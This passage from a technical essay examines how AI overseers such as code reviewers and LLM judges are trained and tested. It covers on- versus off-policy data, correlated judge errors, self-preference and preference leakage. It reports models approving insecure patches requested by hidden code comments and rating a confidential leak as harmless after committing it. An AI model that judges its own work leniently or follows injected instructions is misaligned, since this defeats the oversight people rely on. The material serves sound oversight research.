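The two $\epsilon$ terms are the classifier's error rates in use and on the kind of data it trained on. The divergence $d$ compares how often two classifiers disagree in the two settings:

$$d=2\max_{h,h'}\Big|\Pr_{\text{use}}[h\ne h']-\Pr_{\text{train}}[h\ne h']\Big|,$$

where $h$ and $h'$ range over all the classifiers the learner could represent. Take two possible reviewers, one that checks callers and one that doesn't. They might disagree on 2% of the stronger model's patches and 30% of the coding model's. Half the divergence is then at least 0.28. Training on the stronger model's patches can hardly tell these two reviewers apart, and a 5% error rate there guarantees nothing better than 33% in use, plus $\lambda$.

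The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error any single classifier could have in both settings. It can be large because the overseer is too small to handle both kinds of patch, or because the labels conflict. If a label source gets 10% of verdicts wrong, $\lambda$ is at least 0.10 even when the training patches come from exactly the right model, because no classifier can agree with both the wrong verdicts and the right ones.

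The bound therefore lets us compare the two choices directly. Teacher-made data usually have a larger $d$, while the model's own data with weak labels have $d = 0$ and a larger $\lambda$. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that reducing the divergence may not help when no single rule works well in both settings. Lie detection is an extreme case, because a detector that reads only the reply would have to label identical denials of knowledge differently.

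A company can roughly estimate $d$ without labels by training a classifier to tell the two models' patches apart. If it does no better than chance, that kind of classifier can't detect a difference between the patches. Ben-David and colleagues tried this with Amazon reviews and found that more distant product categories led to larger errors. But the method gives only a lower limit on $d$, and measuring $\lambda$ requires labelled examples from actual use.

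They also worked out how to weight matched and mismatched data when a learner has both. According to the bound, once there are enough matched examples, adding mismatched ones only does harm. The threshold is roughly $v/A^2$, where $v$ measures the learner's flexibility and $A$ is mainly $\tfrac12 d+\lambda$. For a simple word-counting classifier with $v=1{,}601$ and $A=0.715$, it is about 3,130 examples. For a language model, $v$ would be in the billions, so the formula gives no useful number of patches.

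### Own answers or a stronger model's

Several experiments compare the two sources directly, mostly using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). This method trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other.

In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected five responses to each prompt, either from the model they were training or from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. A reward model scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a training pair. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with reference answers.

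| Responses from | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.9% | 65.8% | 50.7% |
| The model itself | 48.1% | 68.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen's first words, then the model itself | 50.6% | 71.9% | 56.1% |

These three models had already been extensively tuned. The result reversed for a Mistral model that had only been through basic fine-tuning, with Qwen's responses working much better than Mistral's own. Wang and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar text does less harm to a lightly trained model, so the quality of the responses matters more.

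The size of the advantage also depends on which stronger model is used. Gemma-2-9B's own responses beat Qwen's by 2.6 points and those of Athene-70B, another large model, by 11.2.

The mixed method in the last row takes only the first two to eight tokens of each response from Qwen. For Gemma-2-9B, this brought the average reward close to that of Qwen's full responses and hardly changed how probable the text was under Gemma. Results eventually got worse as the openings got longer. Wang and colleagues searched for good training settings for the mixed method but used recommended settings for the models' own responses, which may explain some of the mixed method's lead.

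"Quality" here means a reward model's score. One prompt asked about a time the writer had helped someone. On its own, the trained model replied that a language model has no such experiences, which scored 0.08. When given Qwen's opening, "A few years ago", the model made up a story about tutoring a girl called Sarah, which scored 0.23.

### The stage of training

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models two rounds of DPO. The responses in each round came either from the current model or from UltraFeedback, a stored collection of several other models' responses. The same preference model labelled all the pairs. The figures are again AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

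| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored | Stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored | Own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own | Own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama, which had already been through preference training, always gained more from its own responses than from stored ones. Zephyr, which started as a lightly tuned version of Mistral, gained more from stored responses in the first round, but after that it gained four times as much from its own. Phi-2, the smallest model, never did better with its own responses.

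Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and later needs good examples close to what it can already write. They tested this by training Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better but less varied than the stored ones. In the first round, the Llama-3 responses added 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own responses and less than half as much as the stored ones. In the second round, they added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for the stored responses and 12.5 for Zephyr's own.

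So the quality and variety of the responses explain much of the reversal. But Zephyr's own responses still did better than Llama's in the second round, even though Llama had the higher win rate at that point. This is fairly good evidence that matching itself helps.

Sun and colleagues choose a source without training on both. They have a preference model compare the model's own responses with the stored ones, then train on the source that the preference model favors more often. This test picked the better source in most cases. It failed for Zephyr after a first round of training on Zephyr's own responses, when the stored ones worked better. It also failed in one run with a different training method, where Llama's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% after training on the recommended source.

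### Choosing answers that fit

A developer with several good answers to each question can pick the one that suits the student model. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) collected solutions to mathematics, logic and coding problems from half a dozen models and removed the wrong ones. For each problem, they kept the solutions that the student had been most likely to write before training. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 56.7 on a set of benchmarks after training on these solutions, compared with 42.9 after training only on solutions from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest model in the pool. For three other students, the gains were between 2.7 and 5.1 points.

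Taking this further by training the student on its own solutions lowered its scores. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 29.4 after learning from solutions by an already fine-tuned copy of itself, compared with 36.8 for the original dataset. Zhang, Dai and Peng attribute the drop to a lack of variety.

A larger study, *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), found that likelihood alone is a poor guide. It trained five students on long mathematical reasoning from each of 11 teachers. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 52.0% when taught by Qwen-3-8B and 47.3% when taught by the 671B-parameter DeepSeek-R1. (Thinking Machines likewise found that an 8B teacher did slightly better than a 32B one.) But the largest student, Qwen-3-14B, did better with DeepSeek-R1, at 77.1% compared with 74.6%.

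The text that Qwen-2.5-7B found easiest to predict, from a model called Magistral-Small, took it only to 47.6%, probably because there was little in it to learn. The hardest text to predict of the six sources compared led to the worst result, 42.7%. Yang and colleagues therefore look for tokens that have a low probability but still rank among the student's top choices. Their measure is

$$\mathrm{RSR}=\frac{\sum_k r_k}{\sum_k -\log p_k},$$

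where $p_k$ is the student's probability for token $k$ and $r_k$ is the token's rank among all possible tokens. Lower is better. A token with probability 0.05 that is the student's third choice has a ratio of 1.0. A first choice with probability 0.9 has a ratio of 9.5, because it teaches almost nothing, and a 200th choice with probability 0.0005 has a ratio of 26, because it is too foreign. Across the students, the measure's average rank correlation with final performance was 0.86.

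Another option is to rewrite solutions instead of choosing among them. In *Towards On-Policy SFT*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generate each new solution using the student and a copy of it that is given the correct answer. The copy controls the tokens it is confident about, and the student has more influence over the rest. The result keeps much of the student's style, and a filter removes solutions that end in a wrong answer.

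### Changing only who writes the text

In most of these experiments, the quality of the answers changed along with their source. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) varied only whether the student or the teacher wrote the text. The same teacher supplied its full next-token probabilities in both conditions, which kept the signal fixed. Averaged over medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, the best setting reached 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's.

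The choice of divergence mattered more than who wrote the text. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% whoever wrote it, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and usually needed the student's own text to work well. Developers often pair reverse KL with student text and forward KL with teacher text, so anyone comparing the two standard methods can mistake an effect of the divergence for an effect of the text.

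Training on their own text did help students on harder problems. Among students that had learned to combine three numbers to reach a target number, those trained on their own text were 10 to 15% more accurate with four numbers. This advantage didn't reliably last through further reinforcement learning. In another test, the teacher had instructions to reason in Spanish. Students trained on their own text with reverse KL mostly kept answering in English, while all the others switched to Spanish.

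The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most of the teachers' answers were short. For longer mathematics solutions, training students on their own text with reverse KL worked best, but Piskorz and colleagues ran each condition only once.

Two experiments with models that read images had opposite results. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), students averaged 69.8 when trained on their own responses and 68.6 when trained on the teachers', with the same teachers, questions and loss. In *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026), a student fine-tuned on filtered solutions finished 76% of its test answers. On-policy distillation, which trains a student on its own responses, then reduced this to 62% and lowered its accuracy by 5.9 points.

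### What carries over to overseers

All of these studies trained models that answer questions, not overseers. They gave both versions of a model the same prompts and changed only the responses. An overseer's prompt contains the artefact it judges, such as a patch, and its response is the critique or verdict. The studies are therefore evidence about who should write the critiques used to train a critic, but not about whose patches the critic should read.

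The results on fit and training stage probably apply to critics, which also learn to produce long text. They suggest training a weak critic first on other models' critiques, chosen to suit it, and later on its own. Several critics described earlier were trained in roughly this order. The size of the gains is less likely to carry over, because AlpacaEval measures what GPT-4 prefers, while a critic's judgments need to be correct.

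Wang and colleagues tried always using Qwen's response as the preferred one and the trained model's as the rejected one, and this worked worse than using the trained model's own responses for both. A reward model trained on such pairs could score perfectly by recognising Qwen's style, so the result is a warning for developers of reward models, even those that write no critique.

There is less evidence on whose artefacts to use, and it comes from studies of overseers themselves. The choice made little difference to the AUROC of Shum and colleagues' reward models, but the SOLiD probes raised the most false alarms when they were trained on text the model hadn't written and then checked text it had.

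### Own artefacts with stronger labels

The company can avoid the original choice by having the stronger model label the coding model's patches. DAgger does the same for single steps, which is why its bound is based on the states the learner reaches.

Suppose this mixed design has an accuracy of 0.93 on ordinary cases and 0.85 on forgotten callers. It then beats own data with weak labels on both kinds of case, and beats teacher-made data once $p$ passes 7%. But if the stronger model often misjudges forgotten callers, accuracy on them might be only 0.70, and own data labelled by tests would then be better once $p$ passed one third.

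The first drawback of the mixed design is that it needs more teacher queries. The company can reuse a teacher-made dataset indefinitely, but the mixed design needs new labels each time the coding model changes. Labelling 5,000 patches takes 5,000 queries if the teacher gives only verdicts, and 100,000 if it has to correct each step of a 20-step review.

Fewer distinct examples may be enough. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) reports that 16 varied questions worked as well as a full training set and led students to 98.9% of the states that the full set did. This reduces the number of questions needed more than it reduces teacher computation, because the teacher still has to grade every new response. A small set is also less likely to work for patches, since the student would not see a bug that appears in none of the 16 examples.

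The other drawback is that a strong teacher may be much less competent on another model's unusual work, as happened when teachers had to continue long or mistaken student solutions. Distillation can make this slightly worse. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32B teacher's accuracy fell most steeply about 7,400 tokens into the student's text before distillation and about 7,000 tokens in afterwards. The teacher also became less confident, which makes its probabilities differ less between good and bad tokens and so weakens the training signal.

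*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) limits the damage by using the teacher's scores for the whole response when the student is right, and for only the early part when the student is wrong. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) trains the teacher first, rewarding it for reaching correct answers from the student's unfinished work. This reward requires a way to check the answers.

A teacher that labels finished patches has an easier job, because it can write its own review from the beginning. It can still be wrong about the patches, as the Claude models often were in Shen and colleagues' tests. Before paying for thousands of labels, the company could test the stronger model on a few hundred of the coding model's patches with known verdicts, including some with forgotten callers.

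## How each choice hides the evaluator's errors

A company that doesn't know the correct verdicts may test its AI judge by comparing it with a second model, an auditor. Suppose each gives yes-or-no verdicts on the same 1,000 cases and is wrong on 100. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10 cases. They agree on 820 cases, the 810 that both get right and the 10 that both get wrong. Their disagreements expose the judge's other 90 errors.

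Now suppose the judge and auditor share 80 errors. They agree on 960 cases, and the auditor exposes only 20 of the judge's errors. In general, if they share $s$ errors, they agree on $800+2s$ cases and the auditor exposes $100-s$ errors. Among equally accurate auditors, the one that agrees most with the judge therefore exposes the fewest of its errors.

An overseer tends to inherit the blind spots of the model whose outputs it was trained on, whether that is its own model or a teacher. The most convenient model for checking the overseer is often that same model, which shares its errors and so may miss them.

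### Second opinions from similar models

Judges from different companies often make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in 400 pairs from RewardBench. The judges were 91 to 93% accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges with that correlation were each wrong in 80 of 1,000 cases, they would share about 48 of those errors. Their disagreements would expose only about 32 of each judge's errors, compared with 74 if the errors were independent.

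Adding more judges helps less than the number of votes suggests. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, they provide roughly as much statistical information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. For the three commercial models, this is 1.4. A panel of ten, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 on a larger sample and was worth about 3.5.

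The errors of commercial and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, so an open-weight auditor would expose slightly more of a commercial judge's errors than another commercial model would, but someone would have to look through many more false alarms to find them. In the experiment, the six commercial judges averaged 89% accuracy and the open-weight judges 66%. At those accuracies, a commercial judge would make 110 errors per 1,000 cases, of which an open-weight auditor would expose about 62 and another commercial model about 55. The open-weight auditor would disagree with the judge on about 354 cases, compared with 110 for the commercial auditor.

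Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model, even with more effort.

### Judging an action in the same conversation

Coding agents often review their own patches in the same conversation where they wrote them. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects the rating. They asked models to rate a patch in the same turn that produced it, in the next turn, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared in the user's message. The patch stayed the same, so any change in its rating came from where the model saw it.

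When the model rated its own work in the original conversation, its ratings were worse at separating patches that passed software tests from patches that failed them.

| Where the model gave its rating | AUROC on its own patches |
|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 |
| Next turn | 0.92 |
| Same turn | 0.89 |

Scores rose more for wrong patches than for correct ones. In another test, hidden comments in the code contained requests for something insecure, such as an unsafe database query. In one setting, models were five times more likely to approve the resulting patch when they reviewed it as their own earlier work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after it had leaked the document. Giving one model a larger reasoning budget had no consistent effect.

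An AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high for judging patches by reading them. The reward models that Shum and colleagues trained to do this reached about 0.8. The starting level may depend on the particular set of bugs, so the drop is better evidence than the starting level.

Tests on other models' patches would not have shown the drop. When the researchers placed another model's patch in the conversation as if the judge had written it, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the same-turn and next-turn formats. A developer who tested a monitor this way would overestimate how well it works on its own patches and might set the alarm threshold in the wrong place.

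However, the paper is inconsistent about which models produced these figures. According to the caption of the ratings plot, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, but according to the main text, Sonnet 4 was the monitor. If the caption is right, some of the difference between 0.99 and the lower figures could come from using a different judge. A separate comparison, in which many models rated their own and one another's patches, provides better support. Ratings there were inflated mostly when models rated their own work.

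The other model's text may also look out of place. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models notice when someone has inserted text into their side of a conversation. Their answers depended heavily on superficial cues such as formatting tags, and removing the tags changed the answers substantially. Models rarely mentioned the inserted text unprompted, but a test that uses such text can still differ from real use in ways that affect the verdict.

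### What a new conversation can't fix

The simplest remedy is to copy the action and its context into a new conversation and ask for the verdict there. This takes more compute because the judge can't reuse work from the original conversation. Khullar and colleagues tested fairly short tasks, so it is unclear how much the change would help in long agent sessions.

The model also has the same knowledge in a new conversation. If the coding model wrote a patch without checking the callers because it doesn't recognise that they matter, it will probably approve the patch there too.

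Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate failing to recognise an error from failing to act on it. The same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. The *self-correction blind spot* is

$$1-\frac{P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{error in the model's answer})}{P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{same error in the user's message})}.$$

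A model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models that don't reason before answering. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so these models could often correct their own errors but didn't start to without a prompt.

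Training on polished text may explain much of this blind spot. In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "but" that might introduce a correction. Fine-tuning a Llama model on 5,306 reasoning records, many of which contained corrections, cut its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. A critic trained only on finished reviews may have the same blind spot. A test that scores only the critic's verdicts would not show whether a mistake came from the blind spot or from a lack of knowledge.

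The large blind spot came from planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. The models may have known enough to catch more, but the result suggests that changing the conversation would have fixed few of their natural mistakes.

That doesn't necessarily conflict with the near-perfect ratings for code in new conversations, because the tasks and the standard were different. A judge can achieve a high AUROC by giving wrong patches slightly lower scores than correct ones, without identifying what is wrong with them.

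### Does a model prefer its own answers?

A judge that usually picks its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics, coding and factual questions with known answers to distinguish the two explanations. They looked at questions that exactly one of two models had answered correctly. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on a mathematics test, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

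Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that such figures mostly measure how hard the questions are. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the correct solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The excess preference is

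$$\Delta=s(\text{own wrong answer})-s(\text{other model's wrong answer}),$$

where $s$ is the probability that the judge prefers the wrong answer to the same competing response. In their version of the mathematics test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1%, of which 20 points were excess, although this was based on only 20 questions. Across all the experiments they repeated, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Some larger models still clearly favoured their own answers.

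A wrong approval harms the company whether the judge favoured its own work or couldn't solve the problem, but the remedies differ. A different model of similar ability could replace a judge that favours its own work. If the problem was too hard for the judge, a similar model will probably fail too, so the company needs a more capable judge or outside evidence.

Labels can also create favouritism where there was none. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose 20 story ideas from the same list of 200, so that the selections would not differ in writing style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of each selection and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave more than four-fifths of their ratings to two neighbouring scores. But telling judges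 that a selection was their own, rather than another language model's, raised its average score from about 4.5 to 4.9 out of 7, regardless of which model had made it.

Khullar and colleagues found that stating who wrote a patch had little effect on its score, usually less than half a point out of 10. As a share of each scale, this is roughly similar to the effect on story ideas. A company can leave such labels out of its judges' prompts at no cost.

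Models may still recognise their own text when it isn't labelled. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) found that this ability is hard to measure because models often claim to have written text they consider good. Training models to recognise their own text also made them prefer it more often. A company that trains its reviewer to identify who wrote a patch, perhaps for security, should check whether the reviewer's verdicts have become more lenient.

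### A test drawn from the teacher

Suppose the company trains its reviewer on the stronger model's patches and tests it on more of them. The reviewer catches 90% of ordinary faults but only 10% of forgotten callers. If forgotten callers make up 1% of the faults in the stronger model's patches and 30% of those in the coding model's, the reviewer will catch 89% of faults in the test but only 66% on the coding model's patches. Testing on more of the stronger model's patches would estimate the 89% more precisely but would not reveal the gap.

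Testing on the coding model's patches would solve this part of the problem. But if the stronger model still supplies the verdicts, the reviewer can score well by repeating mistakes it learned from that model.

To measure how similar two models' mistakes are, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start with an existing measure called error consistency:

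$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases that both models get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. In the opening example, $c_{\text{exp}}=0.82$. Independent judges score 0, and judges that share 80 errors score $0.14/0.18$, or about 0.78.

Goel and colleagues' own measure, *CAPA* (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), uses the same formula but counts agreement differently. Two different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question no longer count as agreement, and the models' confidence matters. For $D$ questions, with $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ as the two models' probabilities for option $o$,

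$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac1D\sum_{\text{questions}}\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

This is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac1D\sum_{\text{questions}}\frac{1}{m-1},$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option and $m$ is the number of options. The last factor is the chance that two wrong guesses coincide. When there are only two options and the models give each answer with full confidence, CAPA is the same as error consistency.

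Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark various models' written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. After adjustment for the models' real accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. These correlations don't prove that similarity caused the higher marks.

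A plausible cause is that a judge without an answer key accepts the answers it would have given. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When one model acted as the judge, with its own answers as the key, it overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A company that uses a stronger model to assess a weaker one will therefore tend to overrate the weaker model.

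Both studies also found that more capable models make mistakes that are more alike, even when the models come from different companies. A newer auditor may be wrong less often, but it may share more of its remaining errors with the judge.

### Judges that favour their students

A teacher's style can affect a test even when the test includes none of the teacher's own text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same small model on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then used the teachers to compare the students' answers.

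Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$, and let $A_i$ be the average of $W(i,i)$ and $W(i,j)$. The preference leakage score for two teachers is

$$\frac12\left[\frac{W(i,i)-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W(j,j)-A_j}{A_j}\right].$$

If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the scores were 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. The bias was smaller when the judge was less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers.

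| Source of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series by the same company | 2.8% |

The scores for GPT-4o and Llama were close to zero, which could mean that neither judge favoured its student. But the score only compares two judges, so it would also be close to zero if both liked the same features in both students' answers.

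The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, although a small classifier identified the right student 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits roughly halved the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini's students, from 17.5% to 9.0%. Much of the bias therefore seems to come from style, and asking a judge whether it recognises a text would not reveal this bias.

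This makes the teacher a poor judge of whether to train a model on its own outputs or the teacher's. If the company trained one reviewer on the stronger model's reviews and another on its own reviews, then asked the stronger model which wrote better reviews, the first would have an advantage. The advantage may be smaller if the stronger model supplies only preferences. Students trained on each teacher's preferences instead of its answers had a leakage score of only 5.2%.

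Known verdicts can help correct the bias. In a separate test using human preferences, Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 made errors in favour of its students than against them. Adjusting its scores on a held-out set of examples cut the difference from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Changing the prompt or paraphrasing the answers didn't help.

### Crossing artefacts with labels

The company can separate these errors by varying who wrote the patches and who supplied the verdicts. At least one source of verdicts should be unrelated to both models, such as existing tests, planted errors or experienced programmers. Tests written by the coding model don't qualify, because they may leave out the same cases that its patches fail to handle.

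| Patches from | Correct verdicts from | Reviewer's errors this can reveal | Errors it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | Stronger model | Failure to learn the training material | Forgotten callers; mistakes copied from the stronger model |
| Stronger model | Coding model | Obvious faults that the reviewer excuses in polished patches | Subtle faults that neither recognises, such as file conflicts |
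| Stronger model | Outside source | Mistakes copied from the stronger model about its own patches | Faults that only the coding model makes |
| Coding model | Coding model | Slips that the coding model can recognise | Forgotten callers and other shared blind spots |
| Coding model | Stronger model | Forgotten callers that the stronger model notices | Mistakes shared with the stronger model |
| Coding model | Outside source | Errors on the patches it will review, even if both models share them | Faults that the outside source misses |

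Comparing the rows is often more useful than looking at any one result. Suppose the reviewer matches these verdicts at the following rates (the figures are invented).

| Patches from | Stronger model's verdicts | Outside verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 92% | 90% |
| Coding model | 90% | 75% |

When the reviewer moves to the coding model's patches, its score falls by only 2 points measured against the stronger model's verdicts, but by 15 points measured against the outside verdicts. The reviewer and the stronger model are evidently making many of the same mistakes on these patches. With 200 patches in each group, the margin of error on the 15-point drop would be about 7 points either way, so a few hundred outside labels could reveal a problem of this size.

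The company shouldn't use all its outside labels to settle disagreements, because the errors the judges share are among the cases where they agree. In the opening example with 80 shared errors, about one in 12 of the verdicts they agree on is wrong. Checking 100 of those verdicts at random would find about eight errors. If the judges' errors were independent, the same check would find about one.

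If the coding model also reviews its own patches, the company should have it judge each patch twice, once in the conversation where it wrote the patch and once in a new one. Comparing both sets of verdicts with the same outside labels would show how much accuracy the model loses by judging work it has just done.

Each outside source has its own gaps. Tests check only what someone thought to test, and programmers can miss the same subtle fault as the models. Planted errors let the company test directly whether the evaluator catches forgotten callers, but they may be easier to spot than natural errors. Two outside sources help most when they miss different things.

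Some errors can still pass every check in the table. If the reviewer rightly rejects a patch but cites a fault that isn't there, comparing verdicts won't reveal the mistake. The checks will also miss any fault that appears in none of the sampled patches, and their results become outdated if the coding model and reviewer later change together. Suppose a patch removes a login delay that looks like an old performance problem but was added to slow down password guessing. If no test covers the delay and nobody checking the patch knows its purpose, both models and the outside source will approve the change.
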